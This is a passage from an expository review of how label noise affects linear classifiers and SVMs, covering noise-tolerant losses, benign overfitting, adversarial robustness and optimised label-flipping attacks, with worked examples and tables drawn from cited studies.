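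Long and Servedio's theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every distribution, but it does not show that failures are common. They choose the three points after fixing the noise rate and the loss, and the same noise may do little harm to a classifier trained on a different dataset.

A method can tolerate noise and still be inaccurate on clean data. Long and Servedio describe three positively labelled points that a line through the origin can classify correctly, but on which the mean classifier errs half the time, even with clean labels. For example, (1, 0) and (0.05, 0.999) each have probability one quarter, and (0.05, −0.1) has probability one half. The average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the third point a negative score. Adding noise does no further harm because the classifier is already no better than a coin toss.

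Cannings and colleagues dispute the claim that SVMs handle label noise badly. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the noise, label noise does not slow the rate at which an SVM's standard error approaches the best possible value. But their theorem applies to SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, which compares inputs by closeness and allows curved boundaries of almost any shape. Such a classifier can give a distant point like 5 a modest score and still change sign sharply between 10 and 11, which a linear classifier cannot do because its score must change at the same rate everywhere. The two results are therefore compatible, and the three-point example is more relevant to linear classifiers.

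### The Iris experiment

Manwani and Sastry also ran tests on real data, the Iris set, which has four measurements of each flower. They merged two of its three species into one class and flipped labels at several rates, creating ten noisy training sets for each rate. Every training set contained all the flowers, and they tested each classifier on the same flowers with their original labels. The table gives the average accuracy. Its last column comes from a randomised search that aims to minimise the 0–1 loss directly.

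| Labels flipped | SVM | Logistic regression | Least squares | 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.67% | 98.67% | 92.67% | 97.53% |
| 10% | 93.40% | 92.87% | 92.53% | 97.47% |
| 20% | 89.47% | 91.67% | 91.47% | 97.07% |
| 30% | 83.73% | 90.07% | 90.13% | 97.07% |

The 0–1 column barely changes, as the identity predicts. Least squares loses about 2.5 percentage points at 30% noise. It would lose nothing with unlimited data, so this loss reflects the small number of flowers. Without noise, logistic regression is 6 points more accurate than least squares, but with any noise the two differ by at most 0.34 points. This fits the parabola argument, although a single small dataset can't confirm it.

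The SVM's accuracy falls the most and also varies the most, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points at 30% noise. However, Manwani and Sastry set C to 1,000, which on a dataset of 150 flowers means λ is about 0.000007, so the SVM was almost unpenalised. Tuning C might have made the fall smaller.

Manwani and Sastry also describe the two classes as linearly separable, but their SVM got only 98.67% with clean labels, and an SVM with so weak a penalty should then classify every flower correctly. They may have merged a different pair of species from the one they describe. The comparison between methods still stands, but it may not be an example of noise spoiling a perfectly separable problem. It measures only standard error, not how much closer the boundaries learned from noisy labels came to the flowers that the classifiers still got right.

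### How much extra data noise costs

Even a method that tolerates label noise perfectly with unlimited data has to work with a finite training set. The effect is simple to calculate for the mean classifier, which multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results. Suppose the n training points come from two round classes centred at μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d features, and each label is wrong with probability η. Apart from random variation, a correctly labelled point contributes μ to the average and a wrongly labelled point contributes −μ. The average therefore has an expected component of (1 − 2η)‖μ‖ in the direction of μ.

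The random variation does not cancel completely. It leaves a vector with a typical length of √(d/n), and if there are many features, almost all of it points sideways. Wrong labels do not make this vector longer. They only reverse the variation of individual points, which was equally likely to go either way. The tilt θ therefore satisfies, approximately,

tan θ = √(d/n) / ((1 − 2η)‖μ‖)

Uniform noise increases the tilt only by shortening the part of w that points in the right direction. To undo the increase at noise rate η, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data. That is about 1.56 times as much at 10% noise, 6.25 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

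How much the extra tilt matters depends on the amount of training data. The next table keeps ‖μ‖ = 10 and the Euclidean attack budget of 4 from the previous section's table of tilts, with 10,000 features and only 100 training points.

| Labels flipped | Tilt | Standard error | Robust error | Points needed to restore the clean tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45° | below one in a trillion | 0.11% | 100 |
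| 10% | 51° | about two in ten billion | 1.2% | 156 |
| 20% | 59° | about one in ten million | 13% | 278 |
| 30% | 68° | about one in ten thousand | 61% | 625 |

At 30% noise, standard error again barely rises, but an attacker within the budget could succeed on 61% of points. This happens even though the noise is of the most favourable kind and the method is immune to it in the limit.

With a million training points instead of 100, the same 30% noise gives a tilt of about 1.4°, and robust error is almost the same as with clean labels. So for uniform noise and a method of this kind, the disagreement about whether wrong labels are harmless is largely about the ratio of features to training points. The data need not be normally distributed. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that for any distribution whose inputs have length at most 1, the mean classifier's weight vector is, with high probability,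 within a small multiple of 1/√n of its expected value.

### The part of the view that survives

The November 2026 overview by Diochnos gives the same factor in a more general setting. If the learner minimises disagreements with the training labels and at least one of the available classifiers is perfect, the number of examples that guarantees a given standard error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². This is because, by the 0–1 identity, noise multiplies the gap between the disagreement rates of good and bad classifiers by 1 − 2η, and halving the gap between two rates quadruples the number of examples needed to tell them apart.

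The learner can also estimate the noise rate η. A perfect classifier disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, so on a large sample the lowest disagreement rate that any classifier achieves is close to η. This is difficult in practice because it requires the same hard search for the classifier with the fewest disagreements. It also works only if one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, since otherwise the lowest rate includes the best classifier's own errors.

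Random label errors are therefore harmless under three conditions: the flips must be uniform, the training set must be large enough to offset the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², and either the loss must tolerate uniform noise or the classes must be symmetric. The protection extends to robust error when the loss is the squared loss or the mean classifier's, or when the classes are balanced as well as symmetric. For the 0–1 loss, which the theorems in the overview are about, it covers only standard error.

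Diochnos also describes a result by Sloan that slightly relaxes the first condition. The same number of examples is enough even if an adversary can leave some of the randomly selected labels unflipped, because that only makes the data cleaner. An adversary who chooses which examples to mislabel does far more harm. Diochnos constructs a problem where the class depends only on how many of an input's binary features equal 1. In this problem, such an adversary can force a standard error of at least 10% by flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

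## The view that fitting wrong labels makes a classifier fragile

When the training set is large, the mean classifier assigns the correct label to most of the mislabelled points it was trained on. Other learners interpolate the training data, meaning that they fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones. On the view in this section, label noise does harm through interpolation, mainly by increasing error under attack rather than standard error.

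A linear classifier with d features can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, such as three points in a plane that do not lie on one line. A dataset with more features than examples usually meets this condition. Many boundaries then fit the labels, and the hard-margin SVM is the one with the greatest distance to the nearest training point. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) recall the known result that logistic regression trained by gradient descent without a penalty converges to the direction of the hard-margin SVM when the labels are separable.

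Fitting noisy training labels exactly often does not ruin a classifier's predictions, though statisticians long expected it to. In benign overfitting, the classifier fits the noisy labels and its error on new points still approaches the best possible value. Most of the theory of benign overfitting concerns error on unaltered inputs, not on inputs changed by an attacker.

### An error at every wrong label

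A classifier that fits a wrong label misclassifies that training input. If a correctly classified input lies nearby, an attacker can change it into the mislabelled one, and the classifier will get it wrong. This argument applies to any classifier that fits the wrong label, regardless of how it works.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) uses this argument to explain how a classifier can predict well and still have adversarial examples everywhere. One of its methods averages the labels of an input's nearest neighbours, with weights that grow without limit as the input approaches a training point. The method therefore reproduces the label at each training point, even if that label is wrong, but a short distance away the other neighbours outweigh it. Each wrong label thus creates a small "basin of attraction" in which the classifier errs.

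Belkin and colleagues prove that the regions of error around mislabelled training points can be negligible in total size and still be close to every input. They assume that inputs can occur anywhere in a bounded region and that every label has some chance of being wrong. The proof covers the region with small balls. With enough training data, every ball contains a mislabelled training point, so every input has an error nearby. The error rate on unaltered inputs still goes to zero if the method learns the best classifier as the training data grows. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

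Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, supply one for data that falls into clumps. Suppose k balls of radius ε/2 together contain a share c₁ of all inputs, each ball contains at least a share c₂/k, and the inputs in any one ball all belong to the same class. Labels flip uniformly with probability η. If the training set has at least

n ≥ (k / (ηc₂)) ln(k/p)

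points, then with probability at least 1 − p, every classifier that interpolates has robust error of at least c₁ at attack budget ε.

Each training point has probability at least ηc₂/k of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. The chance that none of the n points does so is at most exp(−ηc₂n/k), which is at most p/k under the condition on n. The chance that any of the k balls lacks a mislabelled training point is therefore at most p. Points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so with probability at least 1 − p, every input in the balls is within ε of a mislabelled training point. If ten equally common balls hold all the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 5,300 training points are enough to make every input vulnerable, with 95% confidence.

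Sanyal and colleagues also ran experiments, although on neural networks. In one, they made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel variation to one picture of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the variation was small, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both standard and robust error stayed low. When it was large, the network fitted all of them, and over a range of flip rates standard error stayed close to zero but robust error jumped. The timing is also consistent with the argument. After 20 training iterations, the network had learned a good boundary without fitting the wrong labels. After 160, it had fitted them, and the attack found far more adversarial examples.

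A further experiment supports this view less strongly than it first appears to. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST, a large set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked versions of its inputs, left 997 training examples misclassified, 994 of which had random labels. Although nearly all its errors were on randomly labelled examples, the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the several thousand random labels.

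In this argument, more data makes an interpolating classifier worse, because each additional example may put another wrong label within the attacker's reach. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves a version of this for regression, where the method predicts a number instead of a class, with no restriction on the form of the fitted function. An attacker who can move an input by a given distance will choose, from the training points within that distance, the one with the largest error in its recorded value. For normally distributed errors, the largest of 100 is typically about 2.7 standard deviations and the largest of 10,000 about 4. Peng and Yang call this harm from additional data the curse of sample size. It affects methods that fit the data exactly or almost exactly, but methods that fit loosely enough can achieve the best possible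 rate under attack.

### A theorem for almost any data

The condition that each ball contains only one class is hard to verify for real data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove it. Choose any bounded, closed region that contains a share M of the inputs, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover it. Their Theorem 2 states that if

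n ≥ (8N / (Mη)) ln(2N/p)

then with probability at least 1 − p, every interpolating classifier has robust error of at least M/4.

Some balls in the proof may be almost empty, and others may contain both classes, so Paleka and Sanyal keep only the balls that hold enough inputs of a single class. The quarter can be derived with a simplified count. One class makes up at least half of the inputs in the region, a share of at least M/2. At most N balls contain less than M/(4N) of that class, so discarding them loses at most M/4 and leaves at least M/4. Each remaining ball is full enough that it probably contains a mislabelled point of that class, and every correct input of that class in the ball is then within ε of an error.

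The region can be chosen freely. A small, dense region takes fewer balls to cover and so needs fewer training points, but it gives a smaller lower bound on the robust error. In an example from Paleka and Sanyal, a share r of the data lies in a small cube that a single ball covers. A number of training points proportional to 1/η then guarantees a robust error of at least r/4, however spread out the rest of the data is.

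For data that is not concentrated in this way, the theorem requires a huge training set, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of features. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, a budget of 0.2 per pixel would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. Sanyal and colleagues had observed the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also show that no theorem covering all classifiers and all data can hold with a much smaller training set. They prove that, for points spread evenly over a sphere, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy labels, where d is the number of features, and still have robust error close to zero.

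### Whether a flat boundary fits the argument

Theorem 2 holds for every interpolating classifier, so in principle it covers linear ones. But a linear classifier can usually interpolate noisy labels only when there are few points relative to the number of features, and the theorem usually requires many.

If inputs are spread over a unit square, 10% of labels are wrong and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, it takes 25 balls (here, small squares) to cover the square, and the theorem needs about 13,800 training points for 95% confidence. A line can fit every labelling of at most three points. The gap widens with more features. A linear classifier on MNIST's 784 pixels can fit any labelling of 785 points in general position, far fewer than 10⁷⁸⁴.

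Both requirements can be met if the data is tightly clumped. With 100,000 features and 10% noise, the theorem applies to a training set small enough for a linear classifier to fit if about 140 balls or fewer cover all the data. A collection of email dominated by a hundred or so campaigns, each made up of nearly identical messages, might come close to this. For data this clumped, the theorem would guarantee that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable.

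Outside such cases the theorem does not guarantee vulnerability, but linear classifiers may still be vulnerable. The robust classifier that Paleka and Sanyal construct on the sphere follows the correct rule everywhere except in a tiny region around each wrong label. A linear classifier cannot confine its errors this way, because if it errs at one point, it also errs at every point further out in the same direction. To fit a wrong label, it has to move the whole boundary. Paleka and Sanyal also give an artificial two-dimensional example in which two families of classifiers can fit the same noisy labels. Every classifier in the first family that fits them is vulnerable, while the second family contains one that fits them and is almost entirely robust. The effect of fitting wrong labels on robustness therefore depends on the shapes a classifier can take, and has to be worked out separately for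 linear classifiers.

### Fitted noise in high-dimensional regression

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear models directly, but in regression. The recorded values are a linear function of the input, with weights w*, plus random noise. When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the method picks the shortest. Standard risk is the average squared difference between the prediction and w*·x. Adversarial risk is the same average after an attacker has changed each input by up to ε in Euclidean length. For learned weights w, the worst squared error at an input x is

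(ε‖w‖ + |x·(w − w*)|)²

The second term in the bracket is the ordinary error. The first depends only on the length of w.

Their first theorem assumes the conditions under which overfitting is benign for standard risk. Roughly, a few directions carry most of the variation that matters, and very many others each carry a little. If the noise is not too small, as the training set grows, standard risk goes to zero while adversarial risk goes to infinity at any fixed budget. Adversarial risk grows because the classifier fits the noise. Without noise, the learned vector is a projection of w*, so it cannot be longer than w*.

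Suppose, for example, that there are 100 training points whose recorded values have noise of standard deviation 1, and a million unimportant features, each with variance 0.00001. Each training point's unimportant part has a squared length of about 10, and the unimportant parts of different points are almost perpendicular. The method can therefore fit each point's noise separately by adding a small multiple of that point's unimportant part to w. Together, these additions have a squared length of about 100/10 = 10.

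New inputs hardly vary in any of these directions, so the additions change a prediction by only about 0.01. But an attacker can deliberately change an input in the direction of the additions, and a change of length 1 moves the prediction by about 3.2.

The second theorem concerns ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on w. A stronger penalty shortens w and so reduces how much an attacker can change the prediction. Hao and Zhang show that, under further conditions, every penalty strength involves a trade-off. As the training set grows, either adversarial risk increases without limit, or standard risk becomes larger than the unpenalised method's by a factor that increases without limit. In the second case, standard risk may still shrink to zero, but much more slowly than without the penalty. The trade-off also requires the variances and the true weights to fall off slowly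 from one direction to the next. If either falls off fast, a model that uses only the few most important directions can do well on both measures.

These results do not carry over directly to a classifier. Adversarial risk in regression contains the term ε²‖w‖², so lengthening w is harmful in itself. A classifier's robustness depends only on the size of its scores relative to the length of w. In Hao and Zhang's setting, the predictions are accurate, so they stay near their true values while w grows, and a classifier that used their sign would become fragile too. But a classifier's scores do not have to match any true value, and if they grew in proportion to the length of w, the distance to the boundary would stay the same. Whether fitting wrong labels makes an SVM fragile therefore depends on whether the length of w grows faster than the scores.

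### One hundred points and 100,000 features

That ratio can be calculated for the two round classes from the earlier sections, which have centres at μ and −μ and a spread of 1 in every direction. Suppose there are n = 100 training points with d = 100,000 features, ‖μ‖ = 100, and a share η of the labels are wrong. The classifier is a hard-margin SVM. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) use the same model in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* to explain how such a classifier can fit noise and still predict well.

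Each training point is its class centre plus an individual part zᵢ. The derivation makes three approximations:

- Every zᵢ has length exactly √d, about 316.
- The zᵢ are exactly perpendicular to each other and to μ. In fact the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.003.
- The threshold b is zero, which is reasonable if the classes are equally common and the wrong labels are evenly divided between them. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) supports leaving b out, since it finds that when the variation is equal in all directions, including b does not change how many features benign overfitting requires.

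Let u = w·μ, the score of the positive class's centre. The hard-margin SVM chooses the shortest w for which every training point has m of at least 1, measured against its training label. A correctly labelled point gets u from its class centre, so its individual part has to supply the remaining 1 − u. A wrongly labelled point gets −u from its class centre, so its individual part has to supply 1 + u. To supply an amount a, w needs a component of length a/√d along zᵢ, which adds a²/d to its squared length. The component along μ has length u/‖μ‖. Altogether,

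‖w‖² = u²/‖μ‖² + (n/d)[(1 − η)(1 − u)² + η(1 + u)²]

Write s = n‖μ‖²/d, which is 10 here. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = (1 − 2η)s/(1 + s)

This is below 1, so even the correctly labelled points need a contribution from their individual parts, and every training point ends up with m exactly equal to 1. The SVM therefore coincides with the shortest least-squares solution, which, as Hashimoto and colleagues note, happens in many high-dimensional settings. The cosine of the tilt is the component along μ divided by the length of w. With r = (1 − 2η)², substituting u gives

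cos²θ = rs / ((1 + s)(1 + s − rs))

With clean labels r = 1, and with ten wrong labels out of 100 r = 0.64.

| | All labels correct | Ten labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the class centre, u | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Length of w | 0.0095 | 0.0205 |
| Tilt | 17.5° | 69.2° |
| Distance from the class centre to the boundary | 95 | 36 |
| Standard error | practically zero | practically zero |

The wrong labels lower the centre's score by a fifth and more than double the length of w, so the distance falls by almost two thirds. Most of the extra length comes from the ten mislabelled points. The individual part of each has to supply 1.73, compared with 0.27 for a correctly labelled point. Together, the ten points account for about 82% of the squared length of the sideways part of w.

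Standard error does not reveal any of this, because the sideways part of w barely affects a new point's score. The new point's individual part is almost perpendicular to those of all the training points. New points of the positive class score about 0.73 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so an unaltered one would have to score about 36 standard deviations below average to be misclassified.

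The example also shows that a linear classifier can be fragile in a different way from the one Belkin and colleagues describe. Two points from the same class are typically about 447 apart, so a new input has no mislabelled training point near it, but the boundary is only 36 away. The boundary's tilt makes the classifier vulnerable, and a search for mislabelled neighbours would not detect it.

Fitting the wrong labels matters much more here than having them in the data. Trained on the same 100 labels, the mean classifier would have a tilt of 21.6° and a boundary at a distance of 93 from the class centre. It assigns all ten mislabelled points to their true classes, contrary to their labels. An SVM with a strong enough penalty behaves in much the same way.

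More data offsets the wrong labels for the mean classifier but eventually makes them more harmful for the hard-margin SVM. The next table applies the formula to training sets of different sizes, with 10% of labels wrong in the last column.

| Training points | Distance with clean labels | Distance with 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71 | 49 |
| 100 | 95 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 99.5 | 13 |

Each additional wrong label lengthens the sideways part of w, while the centre's score can't rise above 1 − 2η. The effect resembles the curse of sample size but has a different cause, and it lasts only while the classifier can fit all the labels.

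Moving the classes further apart does not help much either. When s is large, the distance with noisy labels approaches √(rd/((1 − r)n)), which does not depend on ‖μ‖. With 100 points and 10% noise, the limit is about 42. Even if the class centres were ten times as far apart, the boundary would pass within about 42 of each. Hashimoto and colleagues, who studied standard error, found that their error bounds for noisy labels behave differently once ‖μ‖² is well above d/n, and in that range differ from the bounds for clean labels. This change may have the same cause. The example here falls in that range, which they say no earlier work on noisy labels had covered.

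The attacker's change can be small in each feature. A Euclidean change of 36 spread over 100,000 features averages about 0.11 per feature, while each feature naturally varies by 1. The result is similar under the largest-coordinate norm. If μ is spread evenly over the features, a change of about 0.14 per feature moves the class centre to the boundary with ten wrong labels, compared with 0.32 with clean labels.

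### Robust classifiers that fit wrong labels

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove what looks like the opposite. They consider the same kind of data, with a small share of wrong labels, and train a linear classifier on attacked inputs. For a linear classifier the worst attack on each training point has an exact formula, so adversarial training amounts to minimising

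Σ exp(−mᵢ + ε‖w‖′)

where ‖w‖′ is the dual norm of w. The trained classifier fits all the labels, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues prove that its robust error is nevertheless close to the best possible when there are enough features and ‖μ‖ grows at a suitable rate with their number. They count test labels as noisy too, so the best possible value in their theorem is the noise rate. Measured against correct labels, it corresponds to a robust error near zero. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, a 2026 paper whose title describes its subject, credits them with starting this line of work.

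Under Euclidean attacks, the distance from each training point to the decision boundary shrinks by exactly ε for every candidate w of length 1. The ranking of the candidates stays the same, so adversarial training converges to the direction of the ordinary hard-margin SVM. The theorem therefore also describes the hard-margin SVM, but under different conditions from the example, and adversarial training doesn't explain why the results differ, at least for these attacks.

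One of these conditions limits the strength of the signal. Chen and colleagues require d to be at least a large constant times n‖μ‖², so s must be small, whereas it is 10 in the example. When s is small, the formula for the tilt simplifies to cos²θ ≈ rs, and fitting the wrong labels multiplies the distance by about 1 − 2η, which reduces it by only a fifth at 10% noise. With ‖μ‖ = 10 instead of 100, for instance, s is 0.1 and the distance falls from 3.0 to 2.4.

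Frei and colleagues explain why the loss is so mild. They prove that when the training vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equal in length, the hard-margin SVM gives them nearly equal weight, so it is close to the mean classifier. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 100, vectors of the same class are too far from perpendicular for this result to apply, and a mislabelled point gets more than six times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

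The other condition keeps the attack budget below a fixed constant, while ‖μ‖ can grow with the number of features. A boundary can then be much closer to the class centres than the ideal one and still be out of the attacker's reach. The experiments by Chen and colleagues also used a budget that was small compared with this distance. They had 50 training points with 10% noise and, for Euclidean attacks, a budget of 0.1 in the runs that varied the number of features. With 200 features and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, one of their settings for the signal, the class centre is about 4.9 from the ideal boundary, so the budget covers about 2% of that distance. Robust error at so small a budget is a poor measure of how much closer the wrong labels bring the boundary.

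The 100,000-feature example does not meet the theorem's conditions, but it suggests how both sides can be right. The boundary is 95 from the class centre when all the labels are clean and 36 when ten are wrong. An attack of size 20 fails against almost every point in both cases, so a researcher who tested only that size would conclude that the overfitting was benign even under attack. An attack of size 50 still fails against the boundary learned from clean labels, but it succeeds on almost every point against the one learned from noisy labels.

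Hao and Zhang also see no conflict between the theorem by Chen and colleagues and their own results. They read the theorem as a statement about low noise, and it does require the noise rate to be below an unspecified small constant. In regression, too, they find that adversarial risk grows without limit only if the noise is large enough.

Adversarial training could still help in the example if the training budget were larger. With ten wrong labels, a linear boundary that fits all 100 training labels can keep a distance of at most about 49 from the nearest point. Chen and colleagues assume that the budget is smaller than this distance. With a larger budget, no linear classifier can fit all the labels under attack, so training has to leave some of them unfitted. These are most likely to be the wrong labels, because they are the hardest to fit.

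## The view that the choice of wrong labels matters more than their number

An SVM usually remains a useful classifier after a fifth of its training labels are flipped at random, but it may do little better than guessing if an attacker chooses which fifth to flip. In a preliminary investigation, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert turned the choice of flips into an optimisation problem in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. Members of both groups then worked together on the study by Xiao and colleagues, which first appeared in 2015 and compares four attacks that aim to raise standard error rather than robust error.

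### Two nested problems

An attacker who may flip at most L labels wants the flips that do the most harm once the learner has trained on them. One optimisation problem therefore sits inside another:

- The attacker chooses training labels z, which differ from the correct labels y in at most L places, to maximise the error of the resulting classifier.
- The learner chooses w and b to minimise the usual SVM objective, with z in place of y.

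To judge a set of label flips, the attacker has to train the classifier on it. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to check them all on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Choosing the flips one at a time is unreliable, because each flip changes the classifier and so changes how much harm the next one does. Problems that nest one optimisation inside another are strongly NP-hard even when everything in them is linear, so an efficient method that solves all of them probably does not exist.

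The problem is much easier when the penalty is very strong. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to change an SVM's prediction for a single input x. If C is small enough, the score of x is proportional to Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), so each training label's contribution does not depend on the other labels. The attacker can then find the smallest set of flips that changes the prediction by starting with the labels that contribute most to it. Raising error on all inputs is harder even then, because the best flips for one input may be poor ones for another.

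The attacker cannot measure error on future inputs, so Xiao and colleagues instead use the SVM's own objective, measured on the training points with their correct labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, object to using a loss in place of error, because a few points with very wrong scores can raise the hinge loss as much as many narrow misclassifications do.

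### Loss, tilt and groups of flips

Because solving the problem exactly is infeasible, all four attacks in the 2015 study are heuristics. The first, alfa, comes from the 2012 paper. It searches for a set of labels that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. Each training point gets a number between 0 (keep the label) and 1 (flip it). The method alternates between training an SVM on the partly flipped labels and moving the flips to the points where they now best serve this aim. It typically converges after 5 to 10 rounds, and the attacker then flips the L labels with the highest numbers. With 300 training points, this took about three seconds.

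Before any retraining, alfa picks the points with the largest m, which are the correctly classified points farthest from the boundary. Later rounds improve on that choice by accounting for how the classifier changes when it is retrained on the flipped labels.

A variant, alfa-cr, lets the labels vary continuously. It calculates how the learned classifier responds to a small change in each label, moves the labels in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then flips the ones that changed most.

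The third attack, alfa-tilt, maximises the angle between the original weight vector and the one learned after the flips. It draws a random boundary and favours flipping the labels of points that lie well inside their own class according to both this boundary and the real one. Flipping these points pushes the weight vector away from the random direction, and the effects reinforce each other. The attack then retrains the SVM and measures the angle. It repeats this with other random boundaries and keeps the flips that produced the largest angle.

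The last attack, correlated clusters, searches for label flips that do more harm together than separately. It starts with single flips, tries random additions, retrains the classifier after each one and keeps the groups that cause the most errors. The retraining makes it much slower than the other attacks.

These four attacks target SVMs. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attacker who intercepts labels while a model learns in small steps and chooses which to flip at each step to misdirect the update. This choice is easy for logistic regression because flipping a label adds yx/n to the gradient whatever the current weights are, so the attacker can rank the examples by how far −yx points in the desired direction.

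### How far chosen flips can turn the boundary

A calculation for the mean classifier shows why it matters so much which labels are flipped. It uses the two round classes from earlier sections, centred at μ and −μ with a spread of 1, and assumes far more training points than features. Multiplying a training point by its correct label gives μ + u, where u is the point's individual variation. The weight vector w is the average of these products over all n training points, so flipping a point's label subtracts 2(μ + u)/n from w.

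Random flips of a share q of the labels only shorten w, to (1 − 2q)μ. An attacker can instead pick a direction a, of length 1, and flip the points with the largest u·a. Their variation in that direction adds up, so

w = (1 − 2q)μ − 2φ(t)a

where t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q, and φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t. The attacker can choose any direction for a. The largest possible tilt therefore satisfies

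sin θ = 2φ(t) / ((1 − 2q)‖μ‖)

as long as the right-hand side is below 1. Beyond that point, the attacker can turn w to any angle and even reverse it. The table uses ‖μ‖ = 2 and an attack budget of ε = 1 in Euclidean length.

| Labels flipped | Largest tilt | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share below half, at random | 0° | 2.3% | 16% |
| 10%, chosen | 13° | 2.6% | 17% |
| 20%, chosen | 28° | 3.8% | 22% |
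| 30%, chosen | 60° | 16% | 50% |
| 33%, chosen | any angle | up to 98% | up to 99.9% |

The tilt depends on the share of labels flipped, not on the number of training points, so more data does not help. The distance between the classes also matters. With ‖μ‖ = 1, standard error is 16% before the attack, and the attacker can turn the boundary to any angle by flipping about 22% of the labels.

The choice of wrong labels matters much less when features far outnumber training points. In the earlier example with 100 points and 100,000 features, the points' individual parts are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so an attacker cannot find ten that push in the same direction. Any ten wrong labels do about the same damage if they are evenly divided between the classes. The view that the choice matters more than the number is therefore strongest for large training sets with few features,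 where random flips do the least harm.

### The experiments

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested linear SVMs and SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, which can have curved boundaries, on ten real datasets. They compared alfa with random flips and with two simple rules, which flip the labels of the points nearest to the boundary first or farthest from it first. The test sets had 800 points divided equally between the classes, so 50% error is no better than guessing. The next table shows the share of labels each method had to flip to reach 50% error with 300 training points, averaged over the ten datasets.

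| Choice of flips | Linear SVM | Curved SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42% | 32% |
| Nearest first | 72% | 67% |
| Farthest first | 27% | 20% |
| alfa | 26% | 13% |

Random flips ruined the linear SVMs only when nearly half of all labels were flipped, as expected if random errors are mostly harmless. Chosen flips did so with about three fifths as many. The difference varied a great deal between datasets. On the acoustic dataset, alfa had to flip 17% of the labels and random flipping 42%, but on dna both had to flip between 43% and 44%.

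For linear SVMs, the share of labels that alfa needed to flip was roughly the same with 100, 200 or 300 training points. On the acoustic dataset, for example, it was 17.1%, 17.3% and 17.4%. The number of flips therefore grew in proportion to the training set, as in the calculation for the mean classifier.

The curved SVMs seem more vulnerable, but some of them may have been poor classifiers to begin with. With 100 training points from the covtype dataset, randomly flipping only 2.5% of the labels brought the curved SVM to 50% error, so it was probably close to guessing before any labels were flipped.

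The 2015 study began with two artificial two-dimensional datasets, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. Xiao and colleagues trained SVMs on 200 points with C = 1, flipped 20 labels and measured standard error on 800 other points. The four attacks generally did more harm than random, nearest-first or farthest-first flips, even though the random attack used the most harmful of ten draws. In one case, the correlated-clusters attack raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 2.5% to 21.75% on the parabolic data.

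They then used five real datasets with between 23 and 124 features. Each experiment had 500 training points and 500 test points, and they chose C by cross-validation. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error to close to 50%, whereas random, nearest-first and farthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. The correlated-clusters attack did the most harm overall, but alfa and alfa-tilt did about as well on two of the datasets with much less computation.

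A more recent experiment, in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), had similar results with random label errors. Flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by about 7 percentage points and that of a linear SVM by about 5. The classifiers still got 83% and 79% of the test images right.

### Points far from the boundary

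An attacker may not need a sophisticated method against a linear SVM. Xiao and colleagues found that flipping the farthest points first works rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against curved ones. The 2012 results of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert are consistent with this for linear SVMs. They write that alfa needs fewer flips than the other strategies for both kinds of SVM, but with 300 training points and a linear SVM, flipping the farthest points first needed fewer flips than alfa on four of the ten datasets and the same number on one other.

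In a linear SVM, a wrongly labelled point contributes up to C times its input to w, in the wrong direction. A point far from the boundary has a large component along w, so it cancels more of the correct weight than one near the boundary. But with a Gaussian kernel, the boundary can bend around a distant mislabelled point and stay in place elsewhere.

The farthest-first rule can also raise the error too much. In the 2012 experiments it pushed the error of some SVMs with curved boundaries above 50%, and reversing every prediction would then give a useful classifier again. Alfa kept the error at about 50% because it accounts for the retraining.

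### What the attacker needs

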